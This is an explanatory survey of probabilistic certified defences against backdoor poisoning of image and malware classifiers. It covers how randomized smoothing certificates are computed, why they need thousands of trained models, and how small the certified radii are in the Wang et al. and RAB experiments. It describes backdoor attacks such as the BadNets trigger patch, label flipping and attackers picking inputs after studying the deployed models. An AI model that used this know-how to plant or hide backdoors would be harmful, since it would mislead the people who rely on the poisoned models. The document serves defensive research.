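# Probabilistic certificates against backdoor attacks: why they cost so much to compute and how weak they are in practice

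## What a probabilistic certificate against backdoors promises

In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters some of a machine learning model's training examples so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, changes the model's prediction when it appears in a later input. A certificate against backdoor attacks is a proof that one prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had altered up to a stated amount of the training data and put a trigger in the input. Many published certificates are probabilistic, meaning that the proof uses random sampling and has a small permitted chance of being wrong, often 0.1%. To compute one, the defender usually trains hundreds or thousands of models on randomised copies of the data, and the resulting certificate often covers only a small amount of tampering.

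### The attack

The standard example of a backdoor attack uses a road sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs, labelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained a detector on the result. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Triggers can also be much smaller, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough.

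According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the mislabelled images work because the trigger is the only thing in them that fits the label. The trigger is easy to learn, so the model comes to rely on it and applies the same association to new images. In the road-sign experiment the attacker also ran the training, but the survey cites other work from 2017 in which the attacker only added examples to the dataset, and needed far fewer of them. The certificates address the second case, in which the defender runs the training on data that outsiders may have altered.

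Two other attacks are easy to confuse with a backdoor attack. In trigger-less poisoning, the attacker alters only the training data. For example, a spammer can get messages full of ordinary business vocabulary labelled as spam, so that the filter later junks real business email. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the test input. A backdoor attack alters both, so a defence that covers only one can fail. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) used a backdoor attack on malware detectors to break certified defences against trigger-less poisoning and certified defences against evasion.

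### What the attacker may change

A certificate means nothing without a threat model, that is, an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, set it out as four limits:

- how many training examples the attacker may alter
- how far the features of each one (the pixels, say) may move
- how far each label may move
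- how far the test input may move

With the last limit at zero, this is trigger-less poisoning. With the number of altered training examples at zero, it is evasion.

The certified radius is the largest change under which the proof still holds, and its units depend on the threat model. In *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022), it is a number of training examples, each with at most a set number of changed features. In *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), it is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the changes to each training example. Even two radii that both count examples may not be comparable. Rose and Oprea's attacker can replace examples but cannot insert or delete any, whereas PECAN counts insertions and deletions, so one replacement counts as two changes. Rose and Oprea prefer to report every combination of limits on the attacker that a prediction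 withstands, instead of a single number, because raising one limit usually means lowering the others.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "robust to backdoors" should mean. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the strict definition, which requires the prediction to survive any change of size up to R in the training set together with any change of size up to ρ in the test input. Its related-work section notes that some earlier papers used the term for guarantees that do not cover joint changes. The guarantee Weber and colleagues actually compute is of this weaker kind. They take a test input that already contains the trigger, and compare a model trained on images with the trigger pattern to a model trained on the same images without it. Both models are trained with the attacker's labels. For the stop sign,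 such a certificate would show that the yellow squares in the training images made no difference, but not that the Post-it on the sign makes no difference.

### From votes to a radius

The method behind nearly all of these certificates is randomized smoothing, which began as a defence against evasion: add random noise to an image many times over, classify every noisy copy, and go with the majority. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains that the mathematics holds for any function at all, and that the function can include the entire training procedure. So write A(D, x) for the label that comes out when a learner trains on dataset D and then classifies x. The defender wants to show that

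A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

for every dataset D′ and every input x′ that the threat model allows. Trying them all is hopeless. Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible datasets above 10^30 when an attacker may alter just 10 examples out of 1,000.

Smoothing gets around this in four steps. In BagFlip they go as follows.

1. **Randomise.** Draw a fixed number of training examples at random, with replacement. Then change each feature to some other value with a small probability, and do the same to the test input. If the attacker may alter labels, randomise those too.
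2. **Train.** Run the base learner, which is just the ordinary training procedure, on the randomised set, and have the resulting model classify the randomised test input.
3. **Count votes.** Repeat this N times (1,000 in the BagFlip experiments) and count how often each class comes out. The counts give an estimate of p_A, the probability that a model trained on randomised data predicts the leading class, and of p_B, the same for the runner-up. As N is finite, the defender works with a cautious lower bound on p_A.
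4. **Convert.** For a given amount of tampering, calculate how low p_A could fall. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the answer is still above one half. With more classes, it has to stay above the highest value that p_B could reach. The largest amount of tampering that passes is the certified radius.

The vote is stable because a small amount of poison reaches few of the models. If the attacker has poisoned 0.1% of the training set and each model trains on 100 random draws from it, about 90% of the models (0.999 to the power 100) train on no poisoned example, so the poison can affect only the remaining 10% of the votes. Drawing subsets doesn't protect against a trigger in the test input, so BagFlip also randomises the features. A noisy copy of the clean image and a noisy copy of the triggered image will sometimes be identical, and a model has to give identical images the same label.

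### The worst learner that fits the votes

Nearly all of the proof is in the conversion step. The defender has measured p_A on the data at hand and needs to bound it on data that nobody has seen. The bound comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which randomisation has only four possible outcomes, each consisting of a complete randomised training set and a randomised test input.

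| Outcome | Probability without the attack | Probability with the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The attack makes outcome 3 rarer and outcome 4 more common. Suppose the leading class has 95% of the vote without the attack. The defender does not know which outcomes produced those votes (a real problem has far too many to list), and so must assume the worst case, in which the votes come first from the outcomes that the attack makes rarer. From the top of the table, outcome 3 supplies 0.4, and outcomes 1 and 2 supply another 0.5. The remaining 0.05 must come from outcome 4, and is half of that outcome's probability without the attack. With the attack, outcome 3 supplies 0.1, outcomes 1 and 2 supply 0.5, and half of outcome 4 supplies 0.2, for a total of 0.8. This is the lowest share the leading class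 can have under the attack for any learner that gives it 95% of the vote without the attack. Since 0.8 is more than one half, the prediction is certified.

With a vote share of 75% in the same example, the worst learner's share falls to 0.45 under the attack, so there is no certificate. But the best learner with the same 75%, whose votes come from outcome 4 first, would rise to about 0.94. The vote count is the same for both learners, so the proof has to assume the worst one. In this toy example, the defender needs a vote share above 80% to certify anything, however well the actual learner would have withstood the attack.

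The argument can also be put as a guessing game, which is where the statistical test comes in. Someone receives one randomised dataset and must say whether it came from the clean data or from the tampered data. If even the best guesser makes a lot of mistakes, then no learner can vote very differently in the two cases, because anyone could use such a learner to win the game. Weber and colleagues turn this into a general condition for a certificate:

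β\*(1 − p_A) + β\*(p_B) > 1

Here β\*(a) is the lowest rate at which any test can miss the tampering with a false-alarm rate of at most a. The leading class's share can fall to β\*(1 − p_A) at the lowest, and the runner-up's can rise to 1 − β\*(p_B) at the highest. In the four-outcome example with a 95% vote and two classes, both terms on the left equal 0.8.

Weber and colleagues also prove that the condition is tight, meaning that if it fails, there is some base learner with exactly these vote shares whose majority vote the attack overturns. A larger certificate therefore has to use information besides the vote shares and the noise distribution. The proof doesn't establish whether the defender's own learner resembles this worst case. It would be an odd coincidence if a neural network made its errors in exactly the most harmful places, and Zhang and colleagues concede that assumptions about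 the data and the training algorithm could give larger radii.

Some certificates are not tight even in this limited sense. To save computation, BagFlip can leave out some outcomes and treat their votes as lost. If the defender leaves out outcome 4 in the example above, the certificate is still valid, but the guaranteed share drops from 0.8 to 0.55.

### Certified accuracy

Each test input has its own certified radius, so papers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. That size is often a poisoning fraction R, the percentage of the training set that the attacker may alter.

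In one BagFlip experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model could tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could change one pixel or the label in each poisoned training image, and one pixel in the test image. At one of the two noise levels they report, normal accuracy was 97%, while certified accuracy was 72% at R = 0, 46% at R = 0.5% and 4% at R = 1%. Certified accuracy is lower than normal accuracy even without poisoning because the certificate must allow for one changed pixel in the test image and for sampling error in the votes.

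### What the guarantee leaves out

Rosenfeld is explicit that a certificate guarantees only that tampering within the radius did not change the prediction. The prediction can still be wrong, but it would have been wrong without the tampering too. He argues that this is still the guarantee one wants for a loan or parole decision, where the worry is that somebody has rigged the data to force a particular outcome. The guarantee applies to the ensemble's majority vote, so a single model deployed alone to save money would have none.

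A defender who suspects poisoning can still use a certificate, even though the definitions start from clean data, which the defender does not have. The relation "within r changes of" is symmetric, so a certificate computed on the suspect dataset means that the clean version, if it lies within the radius, would have led to the same prediction.

A certificate does not cover changes outside its threat model, and the road-sign attack shows how much this can exclude. A certificate for one changed pixel does not cover a yellow square, and one for changes to features alone does not cover the false "speed limit" labels. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the training set, which a threat model limited to replacements does not allow. They also built a detector of US signs with a backdoor in it and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The trigger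 still lowered accuracy, from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on images with the trigger. A defender who starts from downloaded weights like these could certify every prediction against tampering with the Swedish images and still have the backdoor.

### The charge

The abstract of PECAN describes existing certified defences against backdoors as offering "expensive-to-compute and ineffective probabilistic guarantees". Zhang and colleagues argue that these defences typically need thousands of newly trained models to certify a single test input. A statistical correction lets the defender reuse the models, but only for a fixed number of predictions, after which the defender has to train new ones. Zhang and colleagues also say the defences are ineffective because the noise in the training data reduces accuracy too much on datasets that cannot tolerate it.

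They were promoting a deterministic rival, so their criticism warrants some caution. But the same three people wrote BagFlip, which they call the state of the art among the probabilistic defences, and they had already acknowledged in its paper that its certified radius against backdoor attacks was almost zero on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and on EMBER, a malware dataset. The word "ineffective" does not explain why the radius is so small. The cause could be too few sampled models, a proof that has to allow for the worst learner, or models that really are that easy to poison.

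## Why a certificate needs so many trained models

A defender can calculate, without training any models, how much using only a few would weaken the certificate, because the statistics depend only on the vote count. For a fixed test input, each of the N models votes for the leading class with probability p_A, independently of the others. The number of votes k therefore behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. From k, the defender needs a cautious lower bound on p_A.

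### The bound on a vote share

The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, from a 1934 paper on binomial confidence intervals. It is the lowest vote share that could still have produced k or more votes with a probability above alpha:

lower bound = inf { p : P[Binomial(N, p) ≥ k] > α }

In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) write the same number as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and N − k + 1, which standard software can compute directly. If the whole procedure is repeated many times, the bound exceeds the true p_A in at most a fraction α of the repetitions.

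If all N models agree, the probability in the formula is p^N, and the bound becomes α^(1/N). With N = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.9931. A learner with a true vote share of 0.9931 would still produce 1,000 identical votes one time in a thousand, so the defender can't rule out a share that low. The bound can't be any higher for this N and α, even if the learner would always give the same answer.

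How much this matters depends on how the vote share converts into a radius. With Gaussian noise, the radius is proportional to the normal quantile of the bound. This quantile is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the curve below it. The table gives the bound and its quantile for a unanimous vote and for a 60% vote, with two classes and alpha = 0.001.

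| Models (N) | Bound, all agree | Quantile | Bound, 60% agree | Quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 0.44 | no certificate |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20 | 0.585 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81 | 0.595 | 0.24 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of models adds less to the quantile from a unanimous vote than the previous increase did. Doubling the radius available at N = 1,000 requires a quantile of about 4.93, which takes roughly 16 million models, all of which have to agree.

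Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted this ceiling in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), where they smoothed test images to defend against evasion. A classifier that gives every input the same label is robust to any change, yet the radius they could certify for it grew very slowly with the number of samples. They estimated that certifying a radius of four standard deviations needs about 100,000 samples, though the formula gives nearer 220,000. In their plots, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling. Training on random subsets has a different ceiling because its radius does not depend on a normal quantile.

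Better statistics can't increase the maximum certified radius much. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary, and that randomizing it removes the excess. The defender draws one random number w between 0 and 1, and for a unanimous vote uses (α/w)^(1/N) as the bound instead of α^(1/N). With N = 1,000 and a typical w of 0.5, the quantile rises from 2.46 to 2.50. If w is below α, the bound is 1 and the Gaussian radius is infinite, an odd result that is still within the permitted error rate. Voráček also proves that no other confidence interval with the same error rate is tighter, so anyone who wants a substantially larger radius has to train more models or change the proof.

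### Close votes

When the ensemble is divided, a defender may need many more models to get any certificate at all. If 60 models out of 100 vote for the leading class, the lower confidence bound on its true vote share is 0.44. That is below one half, so the defender can't be confident that this class is the true majority. With 600 votes out of 1,000, the bound rises to 0.55 and a certificate exists, but its Gaussian radius is only about half what it would be if the true share were known to be 60%.

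The number of models needed rises with the inverse square of the margin. Certifying a 60% vote takes around 250 models, and certifying a 51% vote takes around 24,000. Cohen and colleagues measured how often votes were too close to call on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their smoothed classifier had to give only a prediction, with no radius, and it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Those samples were noisy copies of a test image, and models trained on noisy data may well disagree more.

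For vote shares in between, large N buys surprisingly little. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, cut the usual 100,000 samples by a factor of 10 to 100 and found that the radius typically shrank by only about 20%. They approximate the radius from n samples, for noise of standard deviation σ, as

R ≈ σ Φ⁻¹( p_A − z_α √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n ) )

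where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile and z_α is about 3.09 for alpha = 0.001. Take a learner with a true vote share of 0.9. Infinitely many samples would give a quantile of 1.28, and the formula gives 1.13 for 1,000 samples and 0.87 for 100. So if a learner's vote share on noisy data is 0.9 and its certificate at N = 1,000 is disappointing, sampling accounts for about an eighth of the possible radius, and the defender has to look for the rest of the problem in the proof or in the learner.

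The formula can also help a defender decide whether to pay for training ten thousand models. The defender can first train a hundred, estimate p_A roughly, and predict how much the larger number would strengthen the certificate.

With more than two classes, the same number of models gives a slightly weaker certificate, because the defender doesn't know beforehand which class will lead. Cohen and colleagues took 100 samples to pick the class and then 100,000 new ones to bound its share, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes a small pilot followed by a much larger sample as typical. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) avoids the pilot by computing a bound for every class from the same N models and dividing alpha by the number of classes, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously.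 For a unanimous vote of 1,000 models over ten classes, this lowers the quantile from 2.46 to 2.36. Setting aside 100 of the 1,000 models as a pilot would lower it to 2.43 instead.

### A forward pass against a training run

The same statistics apply to smoothing a test image and to smoothing a training set, but the computation per sample differs greatly. Against evasion, a single trained network classifies all the noisy copies of the test image, so each sample takes one forward pass. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 samples per image on a single graphics card (GPU). This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, where each sample took about a thousandth of a second. Researchers who work on evasion already regard that as slow.

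A certificate against poisoning requires training a new model for every sample. Zhang and colleagues report that training the 1,000 models for BagFlip on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, took about 16 hours on one GPU, or just under a minute each. That is about 50,000 times as long as one of the ImageNet samples took, for a much easier task (the hardware may differ, so the ratio is rough). At the same speed, the 100,000 samples that are standard against evasion would take 67 days, and the 16 million models needed to double the Gaussian radius would take about 30 years.

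This largely explains why papers on poisoning use only N = 1,000. Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers, but these were two-layer networks with a training set of 100 images.

### Using the same models again

The computation described so far is for certifying one input. In practice, nobody seems to discard the models after a single certificate. Wang and colleagues, Jia and colleagues and the BagFlip experiments all train one set of N models and use it to vote on the whole test set. PECAN's complaint about the computation needed for a single certificate assumes that the models are not reused in this way.

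After training, certifying a new input takes N forward passes and a conversion from votes to radius. BagFlip's conversion is slow, but it depends only on the vote counts, so Zhang and colleagues calculate it once for every possible count and store the answers in a table. Filling the table for MNIST took 2 hours on one processor core with the approximation that leaves out some outcomes, and would have taken 85 hours without it. The 16 hours of training come to about 6 seconds for each of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, which is less than Cohen and colleagues took for each CIFAR-10 image. The tasks differ, but smoothing over training does not obviously take more computing time per certificate when there are many certificates to issue. All the training happens before the first certificate is issued, and the defender has to repeat it whenever the training data changes.

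Each certificate computed from the shared models has a probability of up to alpha of being wrong. With alpha = 0.001 and 10,000 certificates, up to ten could be wrong on average. A defender who wants 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 are right can divide alpha by the number of inputs, which is called the Bonferroni correction. This works whether or not the errors are related, because the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances.

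Dividing alpha by 10,000 reduces the quantile by only 13% at N = 1,000, from 2.46 to 2.14, because the unanimous bound depends on alpha only through its Nth root. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to alpha.

The loss is worse for close votes. For a 60% vote among 1,000 models, the same correction lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.52 and shrinks the Gaussian radius to about a third of its uncorrected value.

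Zhang and colleagues apply the correction in most of their BagFlip experiments, but leave it out when they compare BagFlip with RAB, because RAB's figures are for one input at a time.

### Do the models have to be replaced?

In PECAN, Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of reuse but say that retraining "is still necessary after a short period". They give this as a main reason to prefer a deterministic defence. Whether they are right depends on what the defender wants the 99.9% to mean.

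Suppose the defender promises only that each certificate, taken alone, has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The defender can then use the same set of models to certify any number of inputs, with no correction for how many, as long as the inputs are chosen independently of the random draws behind the models. On average, at most one certificate in a thousand will be wrong. The errors may cluster, though, because all the certificates rely on the same models, and an unlucky set could be wrong about many inputs.

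For a guarantee that covers all inputs together, the defender must choose the number of predictions in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover any predictions beyond that number. The defender can plan for a very large number, though, because the quantile falls slowly. With 1,000 unanimous models, it is 2.14 for ten thousand planned predictions and 1.92 for a billion. Halving the original 2.46 would take about 10^47 planned predictions.

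The defender doesn't even have to choose the number of predictions in advance if the i-th input gets an error allowance of α/(i(i + 1)), because these allowances add up to α over an endless list of inputs. The quantile for a unanimous vote is then 1.96 at the ten-thousandth input and 1.83 at the millionth. Close votes are again the weak point, since a 60% vote among 1,000 models can no longer be certified once about 7 million predictions are planned. A defender who cares about such inputs might eventually want more models, but could add them to the old ones if the sampling plan allows it. "A short period" seems wrong for either kind of promise.

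An attacker who has copies of the 1,000 models can search for an input on which they happen to agree, although most freshly trained models would vote the other way. The votes on that input are no longer like tosses of a coin with probability p_A, because the attacker picked the input after seeing the votes. The bound can then fail on the first prediction, so counting predictions doesn't help. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which applies smoothing to control systems, gives the general rule, which is either to fix the event before drawing the samples or to use bounds that hold for all the candidate events simultaneously.

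This matters in practice for backdoors because the attacker supplies the trigger at test time and may have studied the deployed system at length by then. Replacing the models every ten thousand predictions would not stop an attacker who obtains each new set promptly. Keeping the models secret would help. Training a new set after the input arrives would also help, but it would mean training a full set of models for every input.

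Another option is brute force: apply the Bonferroni correction to every possible input. Wang and colleagues' digits have 784 pixels, each black or white, so there are 2^784 possible images. If 1,000 models vote unanimously, dividing alpha by 2^784 gives a bound of 0.577, which is still above one half. With the 10,000 classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained, the bound would be 0.946. Bounds corrected this way would hold for every image at once, regardless of how the attacker chose the image or what they knew, provided the defender draws the test-time noise for each image only once.

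In general, a unanimous vote passes this test when the number of models exceeds the number of bits in the input by about ten. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so establishing even a bare majority would take nearly 25,000 unanimous models. Training enough models is practical for small binary images but probably not for photographs.

A deterministic certificate avoids this issue because it applies to the particular models the defender trained, not to an average over models the defender might have trained. PECAN correctly states that this makes reuse simpler, but its argument would be stronger if it were based on attackers who study the models.

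### Stopping early

Fixing the number of models, N, in advance can waste effort in two ways. If N is 1,000, the first ten votes may be enough to show that an input has no realistic chance of being certified, so the other 990 add nothing. Or 1,000 votes may be slightly too few, and the defender can't simply train 500 more models and recalculate, because the first calculation has already used up the permitted error probability.

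Voráček deals with both by using confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously after every vote, so the user can check at any time and stop once the answer is clear. One version recalculates the bound only when the number of votes reaches a power of two, and gives the k-th calculation an error allowance of α/(k(k + 1)). The other uses an imaginary gambler for each possible value of p_A. Each gambler starts with one coin and bets on the votes at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever holding 1/α coins is at most α, so when a gambler reaches that amount, the user discards that gambler's value.

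Voráček's betting method greatly reduces the number of samples needed to certify against evasion. On CIFAR-10, it needed 531 noisy copies on average to decide whether an image was robust at a radius of 0.5. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues, which tries 100 samples, then 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000, needed 1,976. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 for Voráček's method and 4,623 for the earlier one. Voráček offers the method as a drop-in replacement wherever smoothing relies on sampled votes. *RRISE* (2026) surveys this and several related methods, and notes that they reduce the average number of samples but still have to evaluate the base model on noisy inputs.

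The same statistics apply when each sample is a trained model, because the votes of independently trained models on a fixed input can be treated like coin tosses. Most of the saving is lost, though, because it comes from using few samples on easy images and many on hard ones. All the images in a test set share the same trained models. If the defender insists on a result for an image that needs 10,000 models, those models are available for the other images too, so stopping early on the others saves only forward passes.

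The defender does gain the freedom to train in batches. After each batch of, say, 200 models, the defender can calculate the certified accuracy on the whole test set and stop when it no longer improves much. An ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound would not be valid here, since the defender could stop at a lucky moment. A confidence sequence remains valid but gives a slightly weaker bound. With the betting method, 1,000 unanimous votes give a quantile of about 2.3 instead of 2.46.

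When only one prediction matters, as in Rosenfeld's example of a parole decision, the defender can get the full saving. They train models one at a time and stop as soon as the votes show whether the prediction withstands the required amount of poisoning. An easy case might need a few dozen models, but the number could run into many thousands if the required amount is close to the largest that the true vote share supports.

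## Adding noise to every training image: Wang et al. and RAB

The first two attempts to certify a model against backdoor attacks, both from 2020, train multiple models, each on a noisy copy of the whole training set. Every model therefore trains on all of the attacker's images, and only the noise can hide the attacker's changes to them.

### Flipping pixels and labels at random

Wang and colleagues treat the training images, their labels and the test image as one long list of numbers. Their training set was 100 handwritten 1s and 7s with every pixel set to black or white. The list has 78,400 training pixels, 100 labels and 784 test pixels, or 79,284 entries. The noise flips each entry with probability 0.1. The attacker may change any entries, and the certified radius is the number of changes the certificate covers. This is the full backdoor threat model because the attacker can also change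 labels and put a trigger in the test image.

Wang et al. trained 10,000 two-layer networks and tested them on 1,000 digits at 99.9% confidence. Certified accuracy was 36% against two changes in total. Even the smallest backdoor attack that relabels an image takes three changes: one pixel in a training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image. Wang et al. concluded that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors, and called for new theory.

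With 10,000 models, this design could not have certified three changes for any digit. The attack lowers the probability that a changed entry has its original value from 0.9 to 0.1. By the worst-learner argument, certifying two changes therefore requires a vote share above 0.9938, and certifying three requires one above 0.999314. Even when all 10,000 models agree, the lower bound on the vote share is only 0.999309. About 70 more models would have been enough to certify a third change on digits where every model agreed, but a fourth would take about 91,000 models in total, and each further change multiplies that number by about nine.

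Stronger noise lowers these thresholds. If the noise flipped one entry in five, a vote share of 0.992 would be enough to certify a prediction against three changes. But a fifth of the labels and pixels would then be wrong, and networks trained on only 100 images each might not agree often enough to reach that share. Even with the milder noise, nearly two thirds of the test digits did not get a prediction that was both correct and certified against two changes.

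### Gaussian noise and a hash

RAB adds noise to the training examples' features but not to their labels. Weber and colleagues train and use the ensemble as follows.

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of every training example, and train a network on the result.
2. Compute a hash of the trained model's file, which is a short fingerprint of its contents. Use the hash as the seed for drawing one noise vector, also with standard deviation σ, and store the vector with the model.
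3. Repeat until there are N models.
4. To classify a test image, have each model add its own stored noise vector to the image and vote.

The stored noise is needed at test time because networks trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at small radii was about 20% without the stored noise and about 80% with it. The hash fixes this noise once the model is trained, so adding it is part of how the model makes predictions. The proof therefore needs no change, since it concerns only the noise on the training set.

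The radius follows from the guessing game described earlier, in which someone has to tell clean data from tampered data after both have been randomised. Think of the whole training set as one point, with a coordinate for every feature of every image. The attack moves this point a distance L, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pattern sizes. The noise blurs the original point and the moved point into two round clouds. Only the position along the line joining their centres helps the guesser, so the problem reduces to two bell curves whose centres are L/σ standard deviations apart. The lowest share the leading class can have under the attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − L/σ), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile. The highest share the runner-up can have is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + L/σ). The leading class stays ahead as long as

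L < (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r images, L is √r times the size of δ, and the condition becomes

‖δ‖ < (σ / (2√r)) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

### How many images this covers

Suppose σ = 0.5 and 1,000 models all vote the same way. The normal quantile of the lower bound is 2.46, and with two classes the largest permitted L is half of that, or 1.23. A pattern of size 0.1 is certifiable in at most 151 images, and a pattern of size 1 in only one. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a single white pixel on a black background has size 1, and Gu and colleagues found that trigger sufficient on handwritten digits. A one-pixel pattern of size 0.1 changes the pixel's brightness by a tenth of its range.

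The number of poisoned images the defender can certify against falls quickly as the models disagree more. If 900 of the 1,000 models vote for the same class, the defender can certify the prediction against the fainter pattern in about 30 training images, but if only 600 do, the defender can't certify it against the pattern in even one image.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so the same votes certify 151 images whether that is 0.25% of MNIST's 60,000 or 0.015% of a million. To certify ten times as many poisoned images, the defender has to make the noise about three times as strong and still get the same votes, because the vote-share ceiling leaves little to gain from more models. RAB therefore scales badly to larger amounts of poison. In 2026, Rose and Oprea tested it against an attacker who alters training images and the test image but not the labels. Its certified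 accuracy on 1s and 7s was trivial beyond a poisoning fraction of 0.5%.

A different noise distribution doesn't remove the problem. Weber and colleagues also derive a condition for uniform noise, but use Gaussian noise in their experiments because it gives a larger radius. With the same standard deviation of 0.5 and the same 1,000 unanimous models, uniform noise would certify against a one-pixel pattern of size 0.1 in only 11 images. Uniform noise has a limited range, so a single value outside it proves that someone tampered with the data, and every additional poisoned image makes such a value more likely.

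### The experiments

Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of the training images for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and 1% for ImageNette. They trained 1,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette, with σ = 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the others. The attacker's pattern had size 0.1 and was either one pixel, four pixels or a fixed noise pattern blended into the whole image. On MNIST, the blended pattern changes a typical pixel by less than 0.004, which is less than one step in a 256-level greyscale image.

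They measured robust accuracy only on triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network, so the ordinary network scores 0% by construction. The table gives the results for the one-pixel pattern and includes two of the three uncertified defences they ran for comparison. Activation clustering looks for training images that produce unusual activity in the network's last hidden layer and removes them. Spectral signatures finds anomalies by decomposing a matrix of the network's internal features.

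| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, ordinary network | 92.7% | 59.9% | 93.0% |
| Clean images, RAB | 92.6% | 56.7% | 91.6% |
| Triggered images, RAB, certified | 23.5% | 24.5% | 15.9% |
| Triggered images, RAB, correct | 41.2% | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| Triggered images, activation clustering, correct | 64.3% | 31.4% | 44.7% |
| Triggered images, spectral signatures, correct | 3.4% | 31.2% | 47.8% |

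The four-pixel results were similar. The blended pattern was harder on ImageNette, where RAB got 29.9% of the triggered images right and certified 9.2%.

In these experiments, RAB loses little accuracy on clean images. On triggered MNIST digits, activation clustering did considerably better than RAB, but it comes with no proof, and an attacker who knows about it might design a pattern that it misses. RAB's certified accuracy of 23.5% holds for any pattern within the size limit. Weber and colleagues describe the accuracy of all these defences as an upper limit on what RAB can certify, but only RAB's own accuracy is such a limit. Spectral signatures classified 3.4% of the triggered digits correctly, which is below the 23.5% that RAB certified.

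Sampling does not seem to be the main reason for the low MNIST figure. The majority vote was wrong on 58.8% of these digits, correct but without a sufficient certificate on 17.7%, and certified on 23.5%. Training more models or using a sharper proof could have added about 17.7 percentage points at most. The vote-share ceiling didn't limit the result either. A unanimous vote can certify a prediction against changes to 151 images, more than twice the 60 in the fine-tuning set, and a lower bound of 0.94 on the vote share would have been enough even if the attacker had altered the whole set. The ceiling could matter on ImageNette, where 200 unanimous models can certify against changes to at most 13 images.

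The percentages also look worse than they would over a whole test set, because they cover only images that fooled the ordinary network. Some of these may just be hard images, especially when the pattern is this faint. The 80% certified accuracy in the ImageNette comparison with and without stored noise must come from a wider set of images. That comparison also used the blended pattern, and RAB's vote was correct on only 29.9% of the images that had fooled the ordinary network, so RAB could not have certified 80% of them.

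Successful attacks can be rare, as an appendix to the paper shows for networks trained with DP-SGD, a method that limits each example's influence on training and adds noise to the updates. A one-pixel pattern of size 0.1 in 2% of the training images succeeded on 0.2% of MNIST digits and 14.1% of CIFAR-10 images. With σ = 1, certified accuracy at a total radius of 0.2 was 99.8% on MNIST and 69.4% on CIFAR-10, apparently counting all the triggered images. Weber and colleagues had hoped that this smoother kind of training would strengthen the certificates, but saw no significant improvement over ordinary networks.

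All of these tests used balanced datasets, but real data often has many more examples of some classes than of others. *RPP* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned examples, tests RAB with a pattern of size 0.1 in 2% of the images and reports that RAB's effectiveness tends to decline as class sizes become more unequal.

### What RAB's guarantee compares

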